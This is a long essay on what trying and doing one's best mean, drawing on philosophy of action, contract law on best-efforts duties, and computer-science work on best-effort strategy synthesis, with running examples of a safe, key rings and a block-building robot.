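Holguín and Lederman offer two counterexamples to both O'Shaughnessy's principle and Ludwig's. In one, a tennis player uses her weaker hand, and in the other, a person pushes a wall where it is strong. They find both principles plausible enough when the agent's reasons for trying are also reasons for succeeding.

The tennis player is a problem for Ludwig even though he makes an exception for agents who are virtually certain to succeed. Suppose she would beat her opponent 99% of the time with her right hand and 70% of the time with her left. If she plays left-handed, the exception doesn't cover her, because she could well lose. But if she chases every ball and aims for the lines, it would be strange to deny that she is trying to win. Ludwig also allows that an agent may have reasons to avoid certain means, such as an aversion to murder, and the player's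 wish for a closer match could be such a reason.

But almost any reason could count. The lecturer may hate looking for a parking space, and the pupil may prefer looking out of the window to doing algebra. If these reasons count, the principle only requires an agent to use the most effective means that she is willing to use, and even the pupil who wrote one line may have done that. If they don't, Ludwig needs to explain why the wish for a closer match counts. It is hard to see how he could do this without first deciding how much someone has to give up for a goal.

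An agent's reason for avoiding the better means helps show whether she is trying to achieve the goal. The tennis player plays left-handed because using her right hand would make the match dull, but she doesn't avoid left-handed shots on the grounds that they would win points. The person pushing a wall for exercise avoids the weak section because pushing there would topple the wall, so an observer who thought she was trying to topple it would predict her behaviour badly.

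In another version of the example, she pushes on the strong section to show that the wall can only be toppled at its weak section. Her goal here is the narrower one of toppling the wall at the strong section. Holguín and Lederman would add that she is therefore trying to topple the wall, and perhaps she is. But an observer also needs to know about the restriction, because it explains why she never touches the weak section.

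Someone who is trying to reach a goal can rule out means because they are expensive, boring or wrong. It still seems true that, among the means that remain, she prefers those she thinks more likely to work, and that she switches if she learns of a better one that is no more burdensome. Suppose the person at the safe is counting upwards from 0000 when a friend mentions that many people use a year of birth as their code. If she believes him, would lose nothing by switching, and still carries on from 0042, there is some reason to doubt that she is trying to open the safe.

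She tries harder when the limits are wider, that is, when she gives up more of her time, comfort or money for the goal. But she can give up a lot and use it unwisely. A person who enters ten different codes and leaves has a 0.1% chance of opening the safe, ten times the chance of someone who spends ten times as long entering 0000. So an observer can't tell how hard an agent is trying from its chance of success alone.

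### What "best" is relative to

If the code is 7291, the most effective thing she can do is enter 7291. She is able to press those keys, but it would be absurd to say she didn't do her best because she pressed others. Her best has to be relative to what she believes, and O'Shaughnessy and Ludwig both define their standards in terms of the agent's beliefs.

But judging her only by her beliefs can make the standard too lenient. Suppose the owner had taped a note with the code to the side of the safe, and she never looked there. She did the best she could given what she believed, but a friend could reasonably say that she should have looked around before she started guessing.

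Looking around takes time, which is also limited. Suppose she has ten minutes, enough to try 100 codes, and there is a riddle on the door whose answer gives the code. If she spends five minutes on the riddle, she can try 50 fewer codes, which lowers her chance of guessing the right one by half a percentage point. Thinking is worthwhile if she has more than about a 0.5% chance of solving the riddle in that time, since she can still guess for the other five minutes if she fails.

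She might also be able to pay a locksmith £200. If the safe contains £50, nobody would expect her to. If it contains medicine that someone needs tonight, ten minutes of guessing would be far too little effort. She has the same abilities, beliefs and money in both cases, so what counts as an adequate effort must also depend on what is at stake.

In *You're Not Trying* (*Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, 2021), George Sher examines six cases in which someone accuses another person of not trying their hardest. He concludes that the kind of effort needed and the obstacles to it vary greatly, and that trying one's hardest matters less than trying as hard as one could reasonably be expected to try.

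This fits the example of the safe, because what we can reasonably expect depends on what is inside. But it also means that "she should have tried harder" is partly a judgement about what she owed to the goal. Two people who agree about everything she did, believed and was able to do could still disagree about whether she tried hard enough, though they would have no reason to disagree about what she was trying to do.

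### A runner who eases off

It is also unclear whether a person's willpower is one of her abilities. Faulkner (2014), in *Really Trying or Merely Trying*, discusses a runner who wants to finish a five-kilometre road race in under 20 minutes, which means averaging less than four minutes per kilometre. She needs a watch or markers along the road to tell whether she is keeping this pace. She directly controls only how hard the running feels, or her *rate of perceived exertion*. Training has taught her roughly what level of exertion she needs, and that 20 minutes is a real possibility for her.

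The weather, her diet and her health can change what a runner is able to do on the day. Faulkner holds these fixed and compares a good race with a bad one. In both, the runner resolves at the start to run as hard as necessary, and is tempted to slow down halfway through. She may suddenly stop caring about a finishing time she has trained towards for months, and her tiredness makes her want to slow down whether or not she still cares.

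In the good race, the runner reminds herself of her resolution and keeps running. In the bad race, she starts going over her reasons for it again. She never gives up the resolution, so Faulkner thinks she is trying throughout. But resisting the temptation takes willpower that she also needs for running, and she eases off without deciding to.

Faulkner supports this with psychological research on "ego depletion", in which people who had used willpower on one task gave up sooner on the next. This support is now weak, because later attempts to replicate the effect, including a 2016 study in 23 laboratories, found little sign of it. His description of the bad race is still believable, since a runner's doubts could also distract her, so that she slows down without noticing.

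Whether the runner did her best in the bad race depends on whether the strength of her resolve is one of the limits on what she can do. If it is, she did her best, but by the same reasoning nearly everyone always does. If it isn't, she could have run faster, and she fell short of her best without choosing to hold back. Sher's standard is easier to apply, because a coach can expect more resolve from a professional than from a beginner without deciding whether resolve is an ability.

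Faulkner concludes that the runner was *really trying* to put in a racing effort in the good race and *merely trying* in the bad one, and that these two kinds of trying have no element in common. He thinks that when someone really tries to run at a certain level of exertion, her trying just is her running at that level. This conclusion seems stronger than the example requires. In both races the runner aims for the same time by the same method, and the bad race goes wrong gradually, so it would be simpler to say that she puts less effort into the same goal in the bad race.

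But Faulkner also draws a more useful conclusion, that a runner can be wrong about whether she is really trying. She may find it hard to notice when she stops putting in a racing effort, so she may be honest but mistaken when she says afterwards that she gave it everything.

Paying closer attention to her effort may not help either. Faulkner describes Walter Mischel's experiment in which children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. The children who waited longest covered their eyes, sang or made up games. Similarly, Faulkner thinks runners do best when they don't dwell on how hard they are working.

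### Aiming to have done one's best

In *Trying to Try* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, has a different worry, that people who pay attention to their effort are likely to replace their goal with an easier one.

Yudkowsky compares setting out to flip a switch with setting out to *try* to flip it. Someone who sets out to flip the switch looks for the plan most likely to work and carries it out. She knows the plan might fail, but her goal is a flipped switch, not a 97.2% probability of flipping it. Yudkowsky interprets setting out to try as aiming to have a plan that might work, which is much easier because almost any plan might work.

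She could aim to have the best possible plan instead. Yudkowsky replies that this requirement tends to get lost, because people find it far easier to convince themselves that they have maximized their chance of success than that they have succeeded. For example, someone who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. If she has only a dollar left after lunch, she can congratulate herself on using all her available resources. If she doubts that her plan was the best one, she can think of a worse one and compare them. Yudkowsky thinks the choice between aiming to succeed and aiming to have the best plan should make no difference to an AI that can redesign its own planning.

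The danger seems real, as the example of the person at the safe shows. If her goal is to open the safe, her ten-minute limit is an obstacle, and she might ask for more time. With 100 minutes she could enter 1,000 codes and raise her chance from 1% to 10%. If her goal is to have done her best in ten minutes, she has no reason to ask for more time.

Yudkowsky ends by telling the reader to win or fail, because "There is no best." This is bad advice for goals that aren't worth everything a person has. One commenter on the post tried and failed to become a historian, then became a mathematician. He could have put more into history by going without sleep, but he thinks that would have been dumb. Another commenter pointed out that a person who holds back because the goal isn't worth more effort is trying "the optimal amount" and shouldn't call it her best. A third said he sometimes tries a plan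 he expects to fail, to find out what goes wrong.

Yudkowsky also grants that no plan is certain to work and that nobody can succeed just by deciding to. So the person at the safe can't simply obey an instruction to win, but she can still judge each plan by how likely it is to open the safe, and treat "I did my best" as a claim that might be false.

### Whether trying to try is just trying

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a difference between trying to try and trying. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying to do something is the same thing as trying to try to do it.

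They start by comparing trying with beginning. If someone has begun to quit drinking, it would be bizarre to ask when she began to begin, as if that might be a different time. They think trying is roughly an agent's version of having begun something or being in the middle of it, so it should behave the same way.

They also ask what it would be like to try to try and fail. A woman who is asked whether she tried to lift a rock with her mind might reply, "No, but I did try to try." Something must have stopped her from trying, but it is hard to say what. It seems silly to say she would have managed to try if she had scrunched up her face differently. But if a friend advises her to try to try something impossible, she can follow the advice by pushing on a wall.

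Ludwig thinks it sounds odd to say "I am trying to try to open the door". On his account, this would mean that the speaker is doing something with the intention of doing something with the intention of opening the door. But the first steps towards trying to open the door are just the first steps towards opening it, so the extra "try" doesn't describe anything new.

Holguín and Lederman discuss an objection from Adam Elga. A yoga teacher tells her students not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen naturally. One student wants to obey but ends up deliberately breathing from the diaphragm. He seems to have tried to do it without trying to try, since he was trying *not* to try. They answer that a person can try to do something and also try not to, like their darts player who hits the bullseye by trying to miss it. They also suspect that the objection depends on reading "try"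 as "consciously try". The student consciously tried to breathe from the diaphragm without consciously trying to consciously try. But a lot of trying isn't conscious, such as a writer's trying to spell words correctly.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on using "try" in one sense throughout. Holguín and Lederman defend their claim only for the most permissive sense. If the senses differ, someone can easily try to try without trying. Someone who bought tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel could say she tried to try to climb Everest but never reached the mountain. Similarly, Faulkner's runner in the bad race is trying to make a racing effort but isn't making one, so trying to try hard is not the same as trying hard.

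Yudkowsky's complaint also mixes the senses of "trying." The people he criticizes are trying, in the permissive sense, to have made their best effort, so his argument is compatible with Holguín and Lederman's. The woman with the lottery ticket is trying, in the permissive sense, to make a million dollars. She is also trying to have done her best, though she has not come close to doing it.

Their apparent disagreement about whether it is a mistake to care more about the attempt than about success may come from a difference between their examples. Holguín and Lederman's chess player tries her hardest for her friend's sake while hoping to lose, and she is perfectly rational. Her friend is good at spotting sham attempts, so she can only satisfy him by looking for the best moves. The woman with the lottery ticket only has to satisfy herself. Wanting to have tried one's best is probably harmless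 when someone else is judging the effort and can tell a real attempt from a sham.

### Best efforts in contract law

Businesses sign contracts about results that nobody can guarantee, so they often need someone to judge whether a party did its best. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental organization that drafts model rules for private law, sets a standard for this in Article 5.1.4 of its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result has to achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts has to make the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would make.

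A locksmith who promises to open a safe by Friday and fails has broken his promise, however hard he worked. If he promised only his best efforts, he has broken it only if a reasonable locksmith in his position would have done more. He can therefore keep this promise without doing everything he possibly could. But doing what he believed was best may not be enough, because a reasonable locksmith might have known about a tool that this one had never heard of.

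A contract can be unclear about which duty it creates. Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles lists four factors to consider, among others:

- The wording of the obligation. "Will open the safe" suggests a result, and "will do everything he can to open it" suggests best efforts.
- The price and the other terms. If the locksmith charges far more than usual, the owner may be paying for a guarantee.
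- The degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result. A locksmith is less likely to have guaranteed that he could open a rusted antique than a new office safe.
- The other party's ability to influence the performance. If the locksmith depends on the owner to find the maker's drawings, it would be strange for him to bear the whole risk of failure.

One contract can include both duties. The locksmith might owe a result for arriving on Friday with his tools, but only best efforts for opening the safe. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, gives the example of a duty to get clearance from antitrust authorities. Since a company can't guarantee a regulator's decision, it can promise only to work for a favourable one. Parties also use best-efforts clauses to weaken a main obligation when they are unsure at signing whether it will be fulfilled.

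Arbitrators decide disputes by the Principles, even though the Principles are not the law of any country. The entries for Article 5.1.4 in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* include M. J. Bonell's account of one such dispute, a "global" arbitration involving the Andersen Consulting firms.

National courts also have to decide how much a promise of best efforts can cost the person who made it. A United States appeals court considered this in *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979). The Falstaff brewery had bought the Ballantine beer brands, agreeing to pay the seller 50 cents for every barrel of Ballantine it sold and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. Falstaff was losing money, and the man who took control of it cut Ballantine's advertising budget from $1 million to $115,000 a year. The court held that Falstaff didn't have to bankrupt itself to sell Ballantine beer, but that it had broken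 its promise by putting its own profit first without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales.

Falstaff could therefore reject some effective ways of selling beer because they cost too much, just as the tennis player could choose not to play with her right hand, but it still had to consider how well the remaining ways would work.

A court that asks whether someone did what a reasonable person in his trade would do can reach a verdict without finding out what he wanted. A locksmith who promises to do his best to open a safe keeps that promise if he does everything a reasonable locksmith would do, even if he dislikes the owner and hopes the safe will stay shut. An eager beginner who makes the same promise may break it by using the wrong tools, even if he works through the night and tries as hard as he can.

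## Working out the best plan when none is certain to work

Computer scientists define best effort by comparing an agent's strategy with every other strategy it could have used, across all the ways the rest of the world might respond. Unlike a court, which has to compare a locksmith with an imaginary reasonable locksmith to decide whether he used his best efforts, they don't need a reasonable person. They needed this definition for software that designs strategies automatically, for robots among other things, because the software should produce something useful even when no strategy is certain to work.

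### Playing on from a losing position

In *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, Faella (2008) studies two-player games on a graph, a set of positions joined by arrows. Player 1 chooses which arrow to follow from some positions, Player 2 chooses from the others, and they continue forever. Player 1 wins if the infinite sequence of positions meets his goal. A position is *winning* if he has a strategy that guarantees a win from there, and *losing* if he doesn't. He can still win from a losing position if Player 2 lets him.

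The traditional theory is mostly about finding the winning positions, and it treats all strategies as equally good once Player 1 is in a losing one. Faella thinks many applications need more, because Player 2 often isn't really an opponent. In a model of an operating system that divides a computer's time among programs, for example, Player 2 represents the programs, which aren't designed to make the system fail. Engineers may also give Player 2 moves that nothing in the real world could make. A position can then be losing in the model even though Player 1 would often win from it in practice.

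In one of Faella's examples, Player 1 has to visit a certain position infinitely often. Each time he is there, he can either give up or move to a position where Player 2 decides whether he gets back. Player 2 can stop him whenever she likes, so no number of visits brings him closer to a guarantee. But continuing is still better than giving up, because he will succeed if Player 2 always sends him back, and he is certain to fail if he gives up.

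### Comparing strategies

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, apply the same idea to an agent acting in an *environment*, which is everything that the agent doesn't control. An environment strategy is a rule that fixes how the environment responds to each possible sequence of the agent's actions. (A safe with a fixed code follows a very simple one.) One agent strategy and one environment strategy together determine everything that happens, including whether the agent reaches its goal. Let W(σ) be the set of environment strategies against which the agent strategy σ succeeds. Then:

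- σ *dominates* σ′ if W(σ) includes everything in W(σ′). It *strictly dominates* σ′ if W(σ) also includes something that is not in W(σ′).
- σ is *winning* if W(σ) includes every environment strategy that is possible.
- σ is *dominant* if it dominates every other strategy.
- σ is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Suppose a safe is one of three models, each with a different key, and a person can bring only one of three key rings.

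| Key ring | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best-effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | opens | stays shut | stays shut | no |
| b | opens | opens | stays shut | yes |
| c | stays shut | stays shut | opens | yes |

No ring opens all three models, so she has no winning strategy. Bringing ring b strictly dominates bringing ring a, because b opens the safe whenever a would and also opens model 2. If she brings ring a, she is therefore not doing her best. Rings b and c each open a model that the other doesn't, so neither dominates the other. Bringing either one is a best-effort strategy, and no strategy is dominant.

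A dominant strategy can exist when a winning one doesn't. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023), in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean one of two rooms at each step. Its goal is always to clean a room in the same step in which dirt appears there. If dirt ever appears in both rooms at once, the robot must fail. But if it cleans room A whenever there is new dirt in A, and otherwise cleans room B, it succeeds wherever success is possible. The example relies on the unstated assumption that the robot's earlier choices don't affect where dirt appears. Otherwise, there could be a house where cleaning room B when neither room has new dirt makes dirt appear in both at the next step, and the robot would have done better to clean A.

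A similar notion, *remorsefree dominance*, appears in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022). The name fits because an agent that fails with such a strategy would have failed with any other. But a person choosing between rings b and c may later wish she had brought the other ring, whichever she brings, so Aminof and colleagues describe this kind of choice as a gamble.

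The definition gives mostly sensible results for someone who has time to enter 100 four-digit codes into a safe. Entering any 100 different codes is best-effort, because no strategy covers all of those and another one, but entering a list that contains a repeat is not. However, some best-effort strategies are poor. If she hears that many people use a year of birth, ignoring this and counting up from 0000 is still best-effort, since the code might be 0063. Her strategy can also be best-effort if she doesn't look for a note on the side of the safe, since looking takes time in which she might have entered the right code.

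The definition is very demanding in one respect, because it ignores what the agent gives up to pursue the goal. If she gets bored after 60 codes and goes home, staying to try another 40 strictly dominates what she did. The definition would also require a brewery whose only goal is selling beer to bankrupt itself if that would sell one more barrel, which the court in the Falstaff case did not require. Anyone who wants to limit such sacrifices has to write the limits into the goal, as in "open the safe without spending more than £50".

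Dominance can also help decide whether an agent has an excuse for failing. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) hold an agent *passively responsible* for an outcome if another strategy would have prevented it, given what the environment did. The responsibility is *inexcusable* if that other strategy also dominates the one the agent used. Suppose the safe is model 2 and stays shut. If the person brought ring c, she could have opened the safe with ring b, but she has an excuse because, for all she knew, c might have been the right choice. She has no excuse if she brought ring a.

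If she brought ring a and the safe is model 3, her responsibility for the failure is, oddly, not inexcusable, even though she had no good reason to bring that ring. This is because ring c would have opened the safe but doesn't dominate a, while ring b dominates a but wouldn't have opened the safe.

### Testing a strategy one history at a time

An agent that acts for a long time has far too many strategies to compare one by one, but it is enough to look at each *history*, meaning everything that has happened up to some point. Aminof and colleagues call a history winning if the agent can continue in a way that guarantees success. They call it losing if no continuation could succeed, however helpful the environment is, and pending otherwise.

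A strategy also has a value at each history. It is winning if following it from there guarantees success, losing if following it guarantees failure, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when its value matches the history's own value at every history that can arise while the agent follows it. So the agent must guarantee success once it can, must keep success possible as long as it is possible, and may do anything once success is impossible.

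*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot that has to build an arch out of blocks in a workspace shared with a person, who can also move blocks after each of the robot's actions. The robot has no winning strategy, because the person can always take the arch apart. But the person might also stand aside or make a helpful mistake, so the history is pending at the start. If the robot switches itself off, it fails the test, because it has made success impossible when it didn't have to. If the person goes home and can't interfere any more, the history becomes winning, and the robot has to finish the arch. If the person smashes a block that the arch needs and there is no spare, the history becomes losing, and the robot may do anything.

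Faella proved a version of this result for games on graphs, and his proof helps explain what best effort means. Suppose that σ passes the test, but another strategy τ succeeds against some environment where σ fails. Consider the history at the first point where the two strategies choose different actions. It is not winning, or σ would have gone on to succeed, so the environment can still make τ fail after τ's action. It is not losing either, since τ went on to succeed, so σ's action must leave success possible, and the environment can still make σ succeed. A single environment can do both, making τ fail after τ's action and σ succeed after σ's, so τ does not dominate σ.

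This argument also shows how lenient the standard is, because a single environment, however contrived, is enough to defend a strategy. Suppose the person at the keypad has not ruled out that the safe's code changes before each guess, depending on what she has entered so far. Then entering 0000 a hundred times is best-effort after all, because the code might change to 0000 only after someone has entered 0000 ninety-nine times, and the safe might never open for anyone else. So the definition is only useful together with reasonable assumptions about the environment.

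### Computing a best-effort strategy

Aminof and colleagues express both the goal and these assumptions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with words such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The goal might be that the agent eventually grants every request it receives. Standard software for such problems searches for a winning strategy and, if there isn't one, reports that the task is unrealizable. Aminof and colleagues do the following instead, if we leave the assumptions aside and take a goal that the agent can reach in a finite time:

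1. Build a graph whose positions record everything about the history that matters to the goal.
2. Solve the game against a hostile environment. Start with the positions where the agent has reached the goal. Add every position from which the agent has an action that leads back into this set whatever the environment does, and make a note of the action. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Solve the game again with a cooperative environment. This time, add a position if some action and some response to it lead into the set.
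4. Combine the results. Wherever step 2 found an action, the agent takes it. Elsewhere it takes the action from step 3, and if there is none, it can do anything.

In the arch example, step 2 covers the positions from which the person can no longer interfere, and step 3 determines which block the robot places while the person is still there. If there are assumptions about the environment, a further calculation finds the positions from which it can still satisfy them, and step 3 uses only those positions.

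This procedure always produces a strategy, because best-effort strategies always exist. If there is a winning strategy, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, since a winning strategy strictly dominates any strategy that isn't winning. Aminof and colleagues also show that if there is a dominant strategy, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. Someone who wants a winning or dominant strategy can therefore ask for a best-effort one and will get the kind they want if it exists.

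The computation can be extremely slow, but in principle it is no slower than the search for a winning strategy. Both problems are *2EXPTIME-complete*, which means roughly that the worst-case time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formulas. For n = 5 that number is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. An earlier method gave an upper bound with four exponentials instead of two, so the result stated in the 2021 paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", was a surprise. Deciding whether a dominant strategy exists is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

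The worst case comes from turning formulas into graphs and seems to be rare in practice. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compared three implementations of the procedure. The fastest found best-effort strategies more quickly than leading tools found winning strategies alone.

Aminof and colleagues build in a programmer's assumptions by comparing strategies only against environments that keep to them. Another approach is to replace the goal with a conditional, "if the assumptions are true, the agent reaches the goal", and allow any environment. This works for winning strategies, but they show that it can fail badly for best-effort ones. In their example, the Star Wars robot C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship and wants to survive until a friend arrives to rescue it. Its captors have a rule that they dismantle any robot that stops loading while boxes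 are waiting, so refusing to load is certain to fail. Yet refusing is part of a best-effort strategy for the conditional goal, because there could be captors who spare C-3PO if it refuses and otherwise find a legitimate reason to dismantle it. By sparing it, these captors would break their own rule, which would make the assumptions false and the conditional true.

### Maximizing the chance of success

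None of this requires the agent to know how likely anything is. But suppose the person with the key rings thinks the safe has a 0.2 probability of being model 1, 0.1 of being model 2 and 0.7 of being model 3. Her chance of opening it is 0.2 with ring a, 0.3 with ring b and 0.7 with ring c. Bringing ring b is still best-effort, but it is a mistake if she cares only about opening the safe.

Maximizing the chance of success is therefore a stricter standard than avoiding dominated strategies, as long as every circumstance has some chance of occurring. If σ′ strictly dominates σ, it succeeds in every circumstance where σ does and in at least one more, so its chance of success is higher by the probability of those additional circumstances. This means a strategy with the highest chance of success cannot be strictly dominated. But a strategy can avoid being dominated and still have a low chance of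 success, as the example of ring b shows.

This argument fails when some circumstances have zero probability. If the probabilities for the three models were 0.6, 0 and 0.4, then rings a and b would both give her a 0.6 chance, and she could maximize it by bringing ring a, even though b strictly dominates a. Faella gives another example, the game where Player 1 has to return to the same position infinitely often. If Player 2 tosses a coin each time to decide whether to send him back, the chance that he returns n times in a row is 1/2ⁿ. His chance of returning forever is therefore zero, the same as if he had given up immediately, even though carrying on dominates giving up. Faella also shows that a strategy can have the highest possible chance of success against a random opponent without being winning, even where a winning strategy exists. He therefore rejects maximizing the chance of success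 as the only standard, but suggests that some applications could use it in positions where the player cannot guarantee a win.

Broersen's *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (2011) extends *stit* logic, a formal language for statements of the form "the agent sees to it that something is the case", to cover attempts. An agent who misses a target hasn't seen to it that she hits it, so the original language has no obvious way to describe what she did. Broersen adds subjective probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs about what other agents are choosing at the same moment, and defines an attempt to bring something about as a choice that maximizes the chance of bringing it about.

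Because the probabilities are subjective, someone who wrongly thinks that the safe is probably model 1 or 2 can attempt to open it by bringing ring b. This seems right, but the definition is too strict for trying in the permissive sense. It implies that a person who enters codes at random isn't attempting to open the safe, because counting upwards would give her a slightly better chance. Ludwig's least resistance principle is more lenient about such small differences. The tennis player who uses her weaker hand is also a counterexample, since she is trying to win without maximizing her chance. Broersen's definition is more plausible as an account of doing one's best.

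### Goals that no strategy can reach

Suppose the lock has rusted solid and none of the keys will turn. W(σ) is then empty for every strategy, so no strategy strictly dominates any other. Bringing ring a is best-effort, and so is staying at home and making coffee. Probability doesn't help, because every choice has the same maximum chance of success, which is zero. Under Broersen's definition alone, someone who makes coffee is therefore attempting to open the safe.

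Engineers can accept this. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, note that when the goal is out of reach, a best-effort strategy prescribes some action that the rules permit. That action is often to do nothing. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, use best effort as one possible standard for software agents, typically based on language models, that take part in an organization's work. They assume that an agent can always choose to do nothing. In their example, a traveller submits an expense claim, and the process ends if the claim is denied. After a denial, an agent whose goal is to get the claim approved is making its best effort by doing nothing.

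But the definitions cannot distinguish trying from idling in the cases where philosophers disagree about trying. By these definitions, a person who pushes a wall that will never fall is making her best effort to topple it, and so is everybody who walks past. Also requiring a chance of success above zero would exclude the people walking past, but it would exclude her too if she is certain that the wall won't fall, which would bring back the possibility condition.

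One repair is to consider only the environments that the agent has not ruled out. If the keypad is dead but the person doesn't know it, she hasn't ruled out a working keypad, so entering 100 different codes strictly dominates doing nothing. This handles people who don't realize they are bound to fail, but it doesn't help with the person at the wall or the office worker with the softball bat, who are sure they will fail.

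Using two sets of environments at once might deal with these cases. In *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021) look for strategies that suit several assumptions about the environment, even contradictory ones. When the assumptions are nested, so that each allows everything the previous one allows, there is always a strategy that is best-effort under all of them. For the person at the wall, the narrow assumption could be that the wall will stand whatever she does, and the wider one that it might fall if she pushes hard enough in the right place. Any action is best-effort under the narrow assumption, but only pushing that way is also best-effort under the wider one, so she is doing her best and the people walking past are not.

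The result depends on how wide the second set of environments is. If it includes a world in which making coffee knocks down walls, making coffee may qualify again. Ludwig's idea that the agent must think of her action as the kind of thing that brings about the goal could limit the set, but it isn't part of the mathematics. No set, however wide, covers the teacher who tries to trisect an angle with a straightedge and compass, because she succeeds in no possible environment.

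Her case requires a measure of how close she gets, and De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu's multi-tier goals suggest one. The agent has a list of increasingly difficult objectives, such as "clean room A" followed by "clean room A and deliver package B". At every point, it guarantees as many objectives as it can and keeps open as many of the others as possible. The teacher's list could begin with getting within one degree of the correct angle, then within a tenth of a degree, and end with an exact trisection. She can achieve every objective except the last, while somebody who makes coffee instead achieves none.

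This is an improvement, but someone who only wanted a good approximation might draw the same lines, so reaching the easier objectives doesn't show that the teacher was aiming for the hardest one. Some goals also have no sensible list of easier objectives. For example, a safe stays shut whether the code entered has three correct digits or none. It seems that a definition based only on how strategies perform will always need some further fact about the agent to deal with impossible goals. The obvious candidate is an intention, and *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig, 2008) develops a formal logic that connects intentions with attempts. But the definition would then depend on whether people can intend what they think is impossible, which is disputed.

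### Agents that act only on a proof

Software that returns nothing when it can't find a winning strategy resembles an agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this strict rule as a simple model for studying how a program could approve changes to itself, and didn't propose it for everyday decisions.

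An agent that followed the rule would leave all three key rings at home, because it couldn't prove that any of them would open the safe. It wouldn't buy a lottery ticket if the goal was to win, or begin the arch while the person was still in the workspace. It would enter none of the 10,000 codes even if it had time for 9,999 of them, but it would start immediately if it had time for all of them and could prove that one would open the door.

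It would also refuse some plans that are bound to work. Suppose it could build a second agent that uses the same rule and the same axioms. The second agent will act only on a proof of success, so before building it, the first agent must prove that whatever the second agent proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the first agent would have to prove in advance that each of the second agent's actions will succeed, which removes most of the point of building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the "Löbian obstacle".

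Requiring a proof can be sensible if a mistake would be disastrous and doing nothing is safe. But it makes an agent's inactivity hard to interpret. A program that can use a safe's keypad but enters nothing may have no goal involving the safe, or opening the safe may be its only goal and it may be waiting for a proof. In the second case, it has the goal but isn't yet trying to achieve it, even in the permissive sense.

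The rule also treats what the agent knows very differently from the definition of best effort. Suppose the code is the answer to a riddle on the door. Under the definition, entering the answer is a winning strategy even before anybody has solved the riddle, so a person who never enters it is not making her best effort, however long she thinks. Under the rule, the agent needs a proof, so it enters nothing until it has found the answer. Neither the definition nor the rule helps someone decide how long to spend on the riddle before she starts guessing.

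## Searching for means, persisting and giving up

A person who has not solved the riddle on the safe's door can guess, work on the riddle or go home. Guessing and working on the riddle both seem to be ways of trying to open the safe, although she doesn't know that either will work. At some point it may make sense for her to give up, even if she still wants the safe open and has no proof that she can't open it.

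### Aiming at something without knowing how to reach it

*Judgment's aimless heart* (Vermaire, 2024) proposes that if someone rationally does one thing with the aim of doing another, she does the first because she sees it as a means to the second. Suppose a woman at an auction raises her hand to place a bid. Her long-lost twin is in the room and will notice her, but she doesn't know this, so finding her twin is not her aim. She does know that raising her hand burns calories, and she may want to burn more, but that isn't why she raises it. Even if the auction accepts only written bids, she is still trying to bid.

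Vermaire makes this condition easy enough to meet that it doesn't exclude guessing. The agent needs only a low degree of confidence that her action will work, or an impression that it could help, and she needn't be conscious of either. A quarterback whose team is losing can throw a long, desperate pass with the aim of winning the game, even if the odds are too poor for him to intend to win that way. The person at the safe can likewise enter 0042 because she thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the code and no other code looks better.

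Searching is more puzzling. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something he doesn't know. Vermaire's account suggests that a searcher needs a view about how to look but not about what she will find. A reporter can meet a source to learn how high up a scandal goes without having any opinion on the answer. Similarly, someone who replaces the letters of the riddle with numbers can be trying to open the safe before she has any idea what the code is.

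Vermaire thinks the last step of such a search, drawing the conclusion, differs from the earlier ones. To conclude that the code is 7291 as a means to believing the truth, the searcher would already have to think that the code was 7291. He infers that drawing a conclusion doesn't aim at truth, which many philosophers would deny. But his view fits the experience of solving riddles, since a person can work on one all afternoon but can't simply decide to see the answer. Someone who does everything sensible and never sees the answer may have tried just as hard as someone who sees it.

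Vermaire denies that a tendency to behave in the right way is enough for having an aim. He tends to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but he is not aiming at drowsiness. He allows that seeing an action as a means may be a complicated pattern of tendencies. If so, an observer can look for that pattern. For example, someone searching for a code should skip any code she learns is wrong.

A search can also have a recognizable order. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people choose a potion and look for its recipe. Players often tested combinations of ingredients in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, so they had to remember only the last combination they tried. Long before such a player found a recipe, an onlooker could tell from the order of her tests that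 she was looking for one.

### What rationality requires when the means are uncertain

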